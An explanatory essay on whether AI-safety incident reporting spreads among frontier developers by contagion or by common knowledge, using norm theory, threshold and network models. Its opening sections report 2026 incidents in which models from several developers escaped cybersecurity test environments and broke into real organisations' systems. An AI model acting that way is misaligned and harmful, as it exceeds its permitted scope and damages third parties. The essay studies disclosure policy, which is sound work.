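# How Safety Norms Spread Among AI Developers: Contagion Through Partnerships or Common Knowledge of Mutual Commitment

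## What it means for AI developers to share a safety norm

A safety norm among AI developers is a practice that the companies follow partly because they expect the others to follow it and to expect it of them. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Many safety practices benefit each company more if its rivals follow them too. Such a practice might spread from one developer to the next through their dealings with each other, or developers might adopt it only once they all know that the others are committed and that everyone knows this.

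Incident reporting is a good practice for comparing these two accounts. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models broke into another company's computers during a test. The developer has to decide whether to tell its rivals, who may be running the same test with the same fault and would want to know. Reporting the incident could bring bad press or a lawsuit, while a rival with the same problem might stay quiet and keep its customers.

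Something close to this happened in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. It went through 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which versions of its model Claude had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. On 30 July it published its findings and encouraged other developers to make the same check.

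Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July that OpenAI's models, too, had got onto the public internet through a misconfigured test. The dates suggest that Irregular was acting on what Anthropic had told it. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led within eight days, through a competitor and a shared supplier, to OpenAI learning about an incident involving its own models.

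### When a practice counts as a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule of behaviour R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which the parties' interests conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that the rule exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow it on condition that two expectations hold:

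- **Empirical expectation:** enough of the others follow R in situations like S.
- **Normative expectation:** enough of the others expect me to follow R. For some people this suffices, while others conform only if those who expect it may also punish or reward them.

For incident reporting, the population P is the set of frontier developers, and the rule R is something like "tell the others about a serious safety failure". Bicchieri wrote about people, but these developers are companies, so the relevant expectations are those of the executives and lawyers who decide whether to publish.

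Under this definition, a norm can exist without being in force. Bicchieri calls people conditional followers of a norm if they would follow it when their expectations were met, and followers if those expectations are met. A norm can have many conditional followers and hardly any followers. For example, all the large developers might be willing to report if the rest did, yet none of them might be reporting. Silence is therefore poor evidence that developers reject the practice. People also differ in how many others they believe are following the norm and in how many they would consider enough. The second number is a developer's threshold, the number of other adopters it must see or expect before adopting is in its interest. Bicchieri expects nearly every member of a small group to be a conditional follower of the group's norms, so a refusal matters a great deal when the group has only six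 members.

She shows what a norm changes by means of the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by holding back whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. With two developers, and reporting as the cooperative choice, her rankings come out like this:

| Outcome | Developer with narrow self-interest | Developer following a norm of reporting |
|---|---|---|
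| Both report | Second best | Best |
| Only the rival reports | Best | Third best |
| Neither reports | Third best | Second best |
| Only this developer reports | Worst | Worst |

A self-interested developer stays silent whatever its rival does. A norm-following developer wants to match its rival, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to cooperate if the others do and to hold back if they do not. Reporting alone is the worst outcome for both kinds of developer. If a norm-following developer stops expecting its rivals to report, it reverts to self-interested preferences and stays silent.

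Habit and private policy can produce the same conduct as a norm. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anybody else to, and an engineering team may log every failed test out of habit too. A private policy is more deliberate, but a company can also keep one regardless of what others do or expect. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. This company policy would become part of a norm if OpenAI's willingness to keep it came to depend on what its rivals did and on what they expected of OpenAI.

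The state enforces laws. Bicchieri (2014) explains in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a legal rule specifies whom it binds and what happens to those who break it, whereas people enforce social norms informally, through praise, reputation, shaming and ostracism. A developer that faces a large enough fine will report its failures even if it expects every competitor to break the law. In her account, moral rules also apply regardless of what others do. "The others did it" may excuse someone who breaks a social norm but not someone who does serious harm. If a developer would keep reporting its failures after learning that its rivals had stopped, its conduct therefore rests on something other than a social norm.

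People can also accept a norm without showing it in their conduct, because they avoid the situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who accepted the norm of returning favours and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would have to return. AI developers can similarly avoid a norm of reporting incidents by not reading their test transcripts, which leaves them with nothing to report. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them in July only because it went looking.

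### What developers report, and to whom

Shared incident reporting, in the broad sense, means telling other developers, an authority or the public about safety failures and near misses so that others can learn from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, divides this area into three distinct tools in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

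*Information sharing* is an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and usually starts before anything has gone wrong. It also depends on trust, and the Forum warns that its value falls quickly once participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. *Incident reporting*, in the Forum's narrower sense, is a formal, one-way notice to a government body that a qualifying event has occurred, which a law or agreement usually requires. *Incident response* is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, led by the affected developer's own teams and often done under severe time pressure.

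The Frontier Model Forum would have companies report near misses through the voluntary channel, arguing that a duty to report every anomaly would bury the serious cases. It also advises against automatically requiring companies to report to a regulator whatever they share with peers, because they would then share less. Much of this is sensible, though the Forum's members are the companies that a broad reporting duty would burden. Two days after the brief appeared, the Forum told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself.

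How reporting spreads depends as much on the audience as on the type of flow. If a developer telephones one rival, the other developers learn nothing and do not know that the call took place. If it tells a closed group, the members also know who else has heard. A report to an authority may reach no other developer unless the authority passes it on. Publication reaches everyone, including journalists and the lawyers of whoever suffered the damage. The industry therefore often learns most from the reports that leave the reporting company most exposed.

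### The developers and the ties between them

The Forum's sharing arrangement covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, though the Forum says it wants to bring in other frontier companies. Six firms make only fifteen pairs, so the people in charge of safety at each firm could know their counterparts by name.

Forum membership is the tie that the companies built to share safety information. Under a voluntary agreement of March 2025, members exchange information about flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for nine listed safety purposes. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it does not identify the improvements. The agreement also does not clearly cover every safety problem. For example, a supplier's badly configured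 test environment is not obviously a flaw in a model or a threat to one, although what the models did once online would seem to count as a dangerous capability.

Shared outside evaluators are a second channel, and in the summer of 2026 they were a fast one. Irregular had four of the six firms as clients. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both companies attacked real people and organisations during the Institute's tests. The Institute noticed the activity involving OpenAI's models on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and gave OpenAI the details. Because such an evaluator tests models from several companies, it sees that they share a fault before any of the companies can.

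Irregular also owes each client discretion. It declined to go into details when Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then acknowledged that all four developers' breaches belonged to one issue, which it had raised with them in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that because the disclosure was piecemeal, outsiders had trouble telling for seven weeks whether the breaches suggested a worrying fact about AI, as four laboratories each losing control of a model would, or a problem with one supplier's test environment.

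Investment and computing power also tie the companies together. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has long supplied it with cloud computing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it data-centre capacity. These deals give one developer a stake in another's reputation. The contracts are mostly private, so it is harder to establish whether they also oblige a developer to tell its investor or cloud provider about a misbehaving model.

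Staff move between the companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable systems, joined it in 2024. People who change employers bring working methods and a sense of what a responsible company does. Confidentiality agreements should keep them from sharing details of particular incidents, so these moves probably spread practices more than warnings.

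In the autumn of 2026, AI developers were forming more direct ties. OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later in September, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) described plans for a joint body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

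### Spread by contact, or a joint start

A classroom whose teacher is late can illustrate four terms for what might spread along these ties. A student can pick up the rumour that the teacher is late from just one classmate. This is *simple contagion*, in which contact with a single adopter can be enough. Walking out is riskier, so most students will wait until they have seen several others leave. This is *complex contagion*, in which adoption requires contact with several adopters.

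The other two terms describe who knows what. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates them with a class whose teacher will be late. If every student has heard this privately, it is *mutual knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, though each may think she is the only one. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Geurts (2024) draws the same contrast with email. Two friends learn the same thing about a visit whether they receive separate messages or one addressed to both, but only the shared message lets each plan on the other knowing.

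If reporting spreads by simple contagion, it should move through the industry one company at a time, along the ties just described, and soon after each new contact. If it spreads by complex contagion, it should start more slowly. One or two developers would report by themselves for a while, and the rest would follow once enough of their partners had joined to reach a tipping point, beyond which no further pressure is needed. If it depends on common knowledge, there should be little regular reporting until the developers commit together at some open event, and then several would begin at once. Private assurances would not be enough, because a developer could hear in confidence from every rival that it was willing to report and still hold back, unable to tell whether the rivals had heard the same from one another.

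The record so far shows signs of both contagion and common knowledge. Sharing inside the Forum began with a joint signature, as one would expect on the common-knowledge view. The public disclosures of 2026 came one after another, and the first step looks like simple contagion, since a single announcement by OpenAI was enough to prompt Anthropic's search. The later steps fit that pattern less well, because companies took much longer to become willing to discuss the fault publicly than to learn of it. News of it spread within days, and all four of Irregular's clients had the relevant facts by the end of July, but Google's confirmation came in mid-September.

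These events are also hard to interpret because a public disclosure works through contact and common knowledge at once. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July put its rivals in contact with a company that had disclosed a failure, and it made the Hugging Face incident common knowledge among them. But it did not make any commitment common knowledge. Nobody at Anthropic could infer from it that OpenAI would disclose its next failure, or that OpenAI now expected Anthropic to do the same, and a norm depends on both expectations.

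## What a developer gains and loses by reporting before its rivals

A developer that reports a safety failure faces most of the disadvantages straight away, while much of the benefit depends on whether its rivals report too. Whether reporting can spread, and by which route, depends on how the disadvantages compare with the benefits for the first developer to report.

### What a report costs and what it brings

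The largest drawback is probably legal. A developer that investigates a failure thoroughly produces evidence that an injured party can use against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies sometimes bury such findings for this reason, citing evidence from cyber insurance. Talking to rivals is also risky because competition authorities may suspect collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern about this inside the frontier developers.

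Customers may also leave. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives the example of Egghead.com, an online retailer whose customers turned on it after a hack in 2000. It eventually filed for bankruptcy. But the harm from reporting is only the damage beyond what staying silent would cause. If the victim or an outside evaluator already knows about an incident, the news may come out anyway, and a company that seems to have hidden it may fare worse than one that announced it.

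A useful report also explains how the developer had set up its system, and rivals may benefit from that information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) names fear of exposing intellectual property as a cause of under-reporting. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a related risk, that competitors learn what is achievable when a developer warns that an AI system can do something dangerous. In the model, developers with a valuable lead withhold true findings more often because they have the most to lose.

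Reports can also help attackers if they describe an unfixed flaw. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT, a US centre that collects reports of software flaws, and posted details of a fatal flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list. Finally, reports take staff time. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission's reporting form covers the dates of the incident, what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. A large developer can spare the hours, but the engineers who can provide this information are often the ones repairing the fault.

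On the other hand, a developer that reports may earn goodwill from customers and regulators and learn from the reports it gets in return. It also helps prevent accidents that would hurt the whole industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would damage every developer's reputation. However, a developer that stays silent benefits from this protection as much as one that reports, so it has little reason to report on that account.

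### Why two economic models disagree

Around 2000, the US government was encouraging companies to share information about computer break-ins through industry bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Economists began to ask whether companies would do it.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A firm's risk of a break-in falls with its own spending and with whatever its partner shares. Both firms gain if somebody can enforce sharing. In one example, the firms spend 10 and 8 units without sharing. When the first shares a quarter of its knowledge and the second shares half, they spend only about 7 and 6 units and are just as secure.

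If firms choose how much to share, however, they share nothing. Sharing doesn't make the firm that shares any safer, and it lets the partner cut its own spending, which leaves the partner with less knowledge to pass back. The model leaves out lawsuits, embarrassment and any profit a firm makes from its rival's break-ins, all of which would give firms more reason not to share. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified one of the sharing centres, though many of the companies may not have belonged to one.

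Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms sell competing products, and a firm that shares information about its break-ins risks a leak that drives customers away. The more its rival shares, the fewer customers the firm loses from a leak, because they have less reason to think the rival is safer. Each firm therefore shares more when the other does. If one firm commits first, it shares more than it would if both chose at the same time, the other shares more in response, and both earn higher profits.

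This result can reverse when the lessons cut the rival's cost per sale. The rival can then charge lower prices, and a firm may share less when others share more. For AI developers, a report that tells rivals to check their test environments probably has little effect on their prices. A report that saves a rival months of work making its model reliable might lower its prices a lot.

### Six developers and their thresholds

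A small model shows how these costs and benefits determine who follows whom. Suppose that each of six developers decides whether to report. A developer gets a stand-alone benefit *s* from reporting, such as goodwill, and pays a cost *c*. It also gains *b* from each other developer that reports, but only if it reports itself, as in a club that shares its lessons only with contributors. If *m* others report, the developer reports when

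*s* + *b* × *m* ≥ *c*.

Its threshold is therefore (*c* − *s*)/*b*, rounded up to a whole number, with a floor of zero. For example, if *c* is 5, *s* is 2.5 and *b* is 1, the formula gives 2.5, so the developer reports only if at least three others do. A developer whose stand-alone benefit covers its cost has a threshold of zero and reports whatever the others do.

Suppose the six thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with threshold 0 reports unprompted. The developer with threshold 1 sees one reporter and joins, the developer with threshold 2 then sees two and joins, and so on until all six report. Each developer responds to what others have already done, so nobody has to trust a promise.

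If one number changes, so that the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first developer reports and nobody follows, even though one more reporting developer would be enough to bring in the rest. If the two developers with threshold 2 start together, each sees two others reporting, so both continue, and the remaining three join one after another. Either of the two could also restart the chain alone by reporting at a loss until the other joined, but each would prefer the other to bear that loss.

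If all six developers have a threshold of 3, nobody starts reporting. If any four start together, they will continue, because each sees three others reporting, and the remaining two will join. Three are too few unless they accept the loss long enough for a fourth to join. The same companies with the same preferences could therefore end up all silent or all reporting, and both outcomes are stable.

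Legal protection would help by lowering *c*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection, or credit with regulators, for firms that disclose near misses. If such a rule lowered *c* by *b* for every developer, every threshold above zero would fall by one. The thresholds in the stalled chain would become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all six developers would report without any pact. In the case where six developers each have a threshold of 3, the threshold would fall to 2. None of them would start alone, but a group of three starting together would be enough to bring in the rest.

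The model assumes that every developer sees all the others and cares equally about each. Neither assumption is quite true, and the pattern of ties between companies can change which of them report.

### When a silent developer learns just as much

The assumption so far has been that only developers that report learn from the others' reports. But if reports are published, anyone can read them. A silent developer then gets *b* × *m*, and a developer that reports gets *s* + *b* × *m* − *c*. Both gain the same amount from the lessons, so a developer reports only if *s* is at least *c*, however many others report.

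Suppose *s* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3. If all six developers report, each gains 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. If none report, each gets 0. But a developer that stays silent while the other five report gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither contagion nor common knowledge solves it. Reporting doesn't become more attractive as more developers do it, and a developer that is certain the other five will report does best by reading their reports and publishing none. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a reward for reporting or a penalty for silence worth at least 2.

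Many real arrangements fall in between. If silent developers pick up half the lessons, only the other half is a reason to report, so every threshold doubles. A threshold of 2 becomes 4, and a threshold of 3 becomes 6, which cannot be met for a developer with five rivals.

Lessons that silent developers also receive do not always produce a dilemma, though. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm benefits from its rival's sharing even if it shares nothing itself, yet it responds by sharing more, partly because its rival's sharing makes its own less costly. The threshold depends on how much each additional reporter makes reporting more attractive compared with silence, and a fall in the cost of reporting counts as much as a lesson that only reporters receive.

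### How sure a developer must be of its rival

An assurance game with two developers can show how much confidence in its rival a developer needs to report first. Suppose each gains 3 if both report. A developer that reports alone loses 2, and one that doesn't report gets 0 whatever its rival does.

If the rival reports with probability *p*, reporting is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 2. It breaks even with holding back at *p* = 0.4. This is the critical belief, the lowest probability of the other party cooperating that makes cooperating worth the risk. If a lone reporter would lose 6 instead of 2, perhaps because of a lawsuit, the critical belief rises to two thirds. Both developers still want the same outcome, but each needs to be much more confident that the other will report before doing so itself.

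The critical belief also rises if a developer can learn from its rival's reports without reporting anything itself. If a silent developer gains 2 when its rival reports, and a lone reporter again loses 2, the critical belief is two thirds. If the silent developer gains 4, which is more than it would get by reporting too, then reporting isn't worthwhile however likely the rival is to report, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

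Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same kind of comparison to identify five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They wrote about responsible development in general, but the factors carry over to reporting:

| Factor | For a developer deciding whether to report | In the two-developer game |
|---|---|---|
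| High trust | It expects its rival to report | *p* is higher |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if both report | The gain of 3 is larger |
| Low exposure | It loses little by reporting alone | The loss of 2 is smaller |
| Low advantage | It gains little by staying silent while its rival reports | The payoff for this stays near 0 |
| Shared downside | It suffers if neither reports | The payoff for this falls below 0 |

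Askell and colleagues point out that when a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has more reason to trust it in return, and that distrust can grow the same way. They also explain that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, because a company that lets its rival down may lose the rival's cooperation later. A close race makes cooperation harder because it raises the reward for exploiting a rival's restraint.

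### How people behaved in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to this kind of pressure. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It paid 2.4 against a Safe rival, compared with 1 for Safe, and 2 against an Unsafe rival, compared with 0.6 for Safe.

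The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. The company that got furthest won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. A company that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

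Such a prize makes a small lapse very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 each, and two that always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each. But a company that chooses Unsafe just once against a rival that always chooses Safe can expect about 103.

The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's previous move was the best predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

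The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these associations do not show that one player's move caused the other's.

The experiment was about speed and involved no decisions about disclosure. If developers also match each other's conduct in reporting, a developer that reports alone will probably soon stop if it believes its rivals are hiding failures. But players in the experiment could see every choice their rival had made, while a developer usually can't tell whether a silent rival is hiding an incident or hasn't had one.

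### Is incident reporting an assurance game?

Much of the case for a dilemma comes from arguments about the race to build more capable systems. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development can meet the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

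Even the race itself may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each state should prefer restraint if the other shows it too, which makes the race an assurance game. Reporting an incident may also be a different kind of game from slowing down, because it need not delay a release by much. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game. That classification is a plausible starting point, but nobody has measured the payoffs of real developers.

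The better argument for a dilemma is that developers can learn from what a rival publishes without disclosing anything themselves, as Anthropic could from OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. Google kept quiet about its own breaches for about seven weeks, which is consistent with free riding but also with waiting for its lawyers.

Disclosing a fault is less embarrassing for a developer that is one of four with the same supplier's fault than for one that seems to have lost control of its model alone. Closed exchanges can also share their lessons only with members that contribute. The forum post *Openness Norms in AGI Development* draws on models of sharing in science, in which research groups that exchange findings can all improve their chances of success without changing who is likely to win. The post concludes that developers are unlikely to share everything, because some would gain more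 than others. A pact limited to safety information could suit them all, unless the information also helped a rival build more capable systems.

However, a closed exchange has trouble enforcing the bargain. It can exclude a member that never contributes, but it can't easily tell whether that member is hiding incidents or has none to report. A shared evaluator may know, but it has to be discreet. Silent members will therefore often keep receiving lessons, so even a closed exchange moves some way towards a dilemma.

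What a developer gains or loses by reporting first probably differs from one incident to the next. A fault in a shared testing tool is awkward for everyone and of little use for building better models, so reporting it comes close to an assurance game. Developers may report such faults once they have seen enough others do so or are confident that they will. Reporting a failure that reveals a valuable new capability, or that gives an identifiable victim grounds to sue, is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Developers will not report those failures because they have more confidence in their rivals unless the payoffs change too.

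In the model of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, larger rewards for reporting lead developers to issue more warnings, but they also lead rivals to pursue the revealed capability harder after each warning. A confidential channel with the same reward reduces that pursuit, because developers with a lead can report without alerting their competitors. But other developers then learn from the report only if the recipient passes on the lesson.

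## How a practice spreads by contact between organisations

A practice spreads by contact when organisations adopt it because others they deal with already have. How fast it spreads, and whether it reaches everyone, depends on how many adopters each organisation has to deal with before it adopts the practice too, and on which organisations are in touch with each other. Most of the research concerns large populations of people, so we also need to work out which results still hold for six companies.

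### When one contact is enough

The usual model of simple contagion treats a practice like a cold. Let *x* be the share of organisations that have adopted it, and suppose that organisations meet at random. A meeting can pass the practice on only if one side has adopted and the other has not, and the share of such meetings is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). If *β* measures how often these meetings happen and succeed, the share of adopters grows at the rate

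d*x*/d*t* = *β* *x* (1 − *x*).

This is the logistic equation. If the share at the start is *x*₀, its solution is

*x*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *k*e^(−*βt*)), where *k* = (1 − *x*₀)/*x*₀.

The resulting curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, fastest when half have adopted, and slow at the end because few are left to convince. If one of six developers has adopted at the start and *β* is 1 per month, the model gives three adopters after about 1.6 months and five after about 3.2. A smooth curve is only a rough guide for six companies, because the number of adopters is always a whole number.

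People mostly talk to their friends, who mostly talk to one another. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) explains why this can make acquaintances matter more than friends. If Ann is close to both Bob and Carol, then Bob and Carol will probably get to know each other too. A tie that is the only connection between two circles of people, which network researchers call a bridge, is therefore nearly always a weak one, between acquaintances. When people tell a rumour only to close friends, it keeps coming back to those who have already heard it. It reaches new circles when they tell acquaintances.

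Granovetter cites an analysis of 651 maps of friendship groups. In 90% of them, pairs of people who shared a close friend but had no tie to each other were rarer than expected by chance. He also allows that in a small group, a strong tie can be the only link between two members, an exception that matters here.

Warnings travel well along weak ties because a warning is useful even if it comes from only one source. In July 2026, OpenAI learned about the badly configured test environment from a single notice sent by Irregular. But Granovetter claimed more broadly that "whatever is to be diffused" goes further through weak ties, including risky innovations. Later researchers dispute that this is true of risky innovations.

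### How one member can change the outcome

The chain of six developers with thresholds from 0 to 5 is a small version of an example in Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window but nobody joins.

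The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Granovetter concludes that you can't safely infer what people want from what the group does.

He also gives a general rule: if a share *r* of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is *F*(*r*), the share whose threshold is at or below *r*. The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. When thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the size of the riot depends on how widely they vary. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the riot grows gradually to about six people. Just above that value, nearly all 100 people riot, although the average threshold is the same.

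This kind of luck matters even more in small groups. Suppose each of six developers is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 5. The chain reaches all six only 36% of the time, and 47% of the time it stops with at most one developer reporting. An industry could therefore stay silent even though its members are, on average, no more reluctant than those of an industry where everyone reports.

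Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone responds equally to everyone else. He relaxed this by giving friends more weight than strangers. For example, someone with a threshold of 50% would not join a riot if 48 of 100 people were rioting. But if she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them are rioting, and each friend counts double, she perceives 63 out of 120 rioting, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendship can also stop a riot, since the most common result in most versions was a single rioter when he added friendships to a simulated crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99.

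### Why costly practices need several adopters

The dispute over weak ties is about how many sources a person needs before adopting a practice. According to Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, long ties speed the spread of news and disease but can hinder the spread of costly, risky or controversial practices, because contact with one adopter is often not enough.

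Repeated contact with one carrier can be enough to spread a cold. If each contact has a 20% chance of passing it on, five contacts give a 67% chance, since 1 − 0.8⁵ is about 0.67. In a complex contagion, adoption depends on how many different adopters someone hears from, so five conversations with the same adopter count as one source. A developer with a threshold of 2, meaning it needs to hear from two adopters before it starts reporting, would stay silent however often the same rival recommended reporting.

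Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people might need several sources. Some practices have greater benefits or fewer drawbacks when more people have adopted them, which explains the thresholds in the previous section. People may also doubt that a new practice works until they see others use it, as doctors did with a new drug. They may fear looking deviant. And they may catch one another's excitement at gatherings such as protests. The first three reasons plausibly apply to incident reporting. A general counsel who has seen three competitors publish reports without disaster has better evidence than one who has seen only one do so, and can more easily defend the decision to the board.

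If people need several sources before they adopt a practice, a single tie between two groups isn't enough to spread it. The groups need a wide bridge, meaning one with several ties. In a large ring where everyone has ties to the nearest few people on each side, a practice with a threshold of *a*, meaning that each person adopts it after contact with *a* adopters, needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to pass from one neighbourhood to the next. That is one tie for a threshold of 1, three for a threshold of 2, and six for a threshold of 3. With a threshold of 2, the first newcomer needs two ties to adopters across the bridge, and a second newcomer who also knows the first needs only one.

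Replacing one local tie with a random tie across the ring gives a simple contagion a shortcut, but it usually doesn't help a complex contagion. Three random ties are very unlikely to land in the same neighbourhood, and removing local ties may break the chain the contagion was spreading along. Centola and Macy simulated grids of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each and replaced more and more of the local ties with random ones. For low thresholds above 1, a few random ties made no difference, a moderate number sped up the spread, and beyond a critical number the practice almost never took off. For higher thresholds, even a moderate number did not help.

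Complex contagion can be fast, though. In March 2013, nearly three million Facebook users changed their profile picture within a week to an equals sign supporting same-sex marriage. The sociologist Centola reports in *Complex contagions* that two Facebook researchers found most users changed their picture only after several friends had, while popular photos typically spread after a single contact. Changing a picture takes seconds, so people probably waited because they risked an argument with friends who disagreed.

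The shape of the adoption curve also doesn't show which kind of contagion produced it because, as Centola and Macy point out, complex contagions often follow an S-curve as well. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher has to know how many adopters each person had already seen.

### Six developers in a ring

A small example shows what extra ties do. Six developers, A to F, form a ring, and each pays attention only to its partners. In one version, each has two partners, the developers on either side. In the other, each has four, the two nearest on each side, so its partners include every other developer except the one opposite.

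Suppose everyone has a threshold of 2, and A and B start reporting. If each has two partners, C sees only B report, F sees only A, and D and E see no reports, so none of the four joins.

When each developer has four partners, C and F both see A and B reporting, so they join. D and E then each see three reporting partners and join too, so all six are reporting after two rounds. A and B have to keep reporting at first, even though each sees only the other reporting, which isn't enough to meet its own threshold. If they stopped after one round, the practice could die out or repeatedly stop and restart.

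| | Two partners each | Four partners each |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1, A starts | All six report after three rounds | All six report after two rounds |
| Threshold 2, A and B start | Nobody joins | All six report after two rounds |

With a threshold of 1, extra ties only save time. With a threshold of 2, they decide whether the practice spreads.

How far the practice spreads also depends on which developers start it. In the ring where each developer has two partners, if A and C start, B joins because both its partners report, but the practice goes no further. If A, C and E start, each of the others has two reporting partners, so everyone joins. A regulator or industry body that could persuade only three developers would do well to choose them this way.

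### When a practice can reach everyone

*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) shows which networks let a practice spread from a small group to a whole population. The model assumes an infinite population in which each member has a limited number of partners and makes the same choice towards all of them. In every round, each member makes the choice that would have served it best given its partners' choices in the previous round, which economists call best response.

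If every pair of partners plays the same assurance game, a developer reports when the share of its partners already reporting is at least the critical belief *q*. In the two-developer game, *q* was the lowest probability of the rival reporting at which reporting was worth the risk. A developer with a critical belief of 0.4 and five partners reports if at least two of them do.

Each network has a highest value of *q* at which a practice can spread from some finite group to everyone. This limit is one half on a line, where everyone has two partners, and one quarter on a square grid, where everyone has four. A practice with a critical belief of 0.4 can therefore spread to everyone on the line but not on the grid. More partners do not always lower the limit. On a grid where everyone also deals with people several steps away in all directions, it is close to one half, because neighbours have many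 partners in common.

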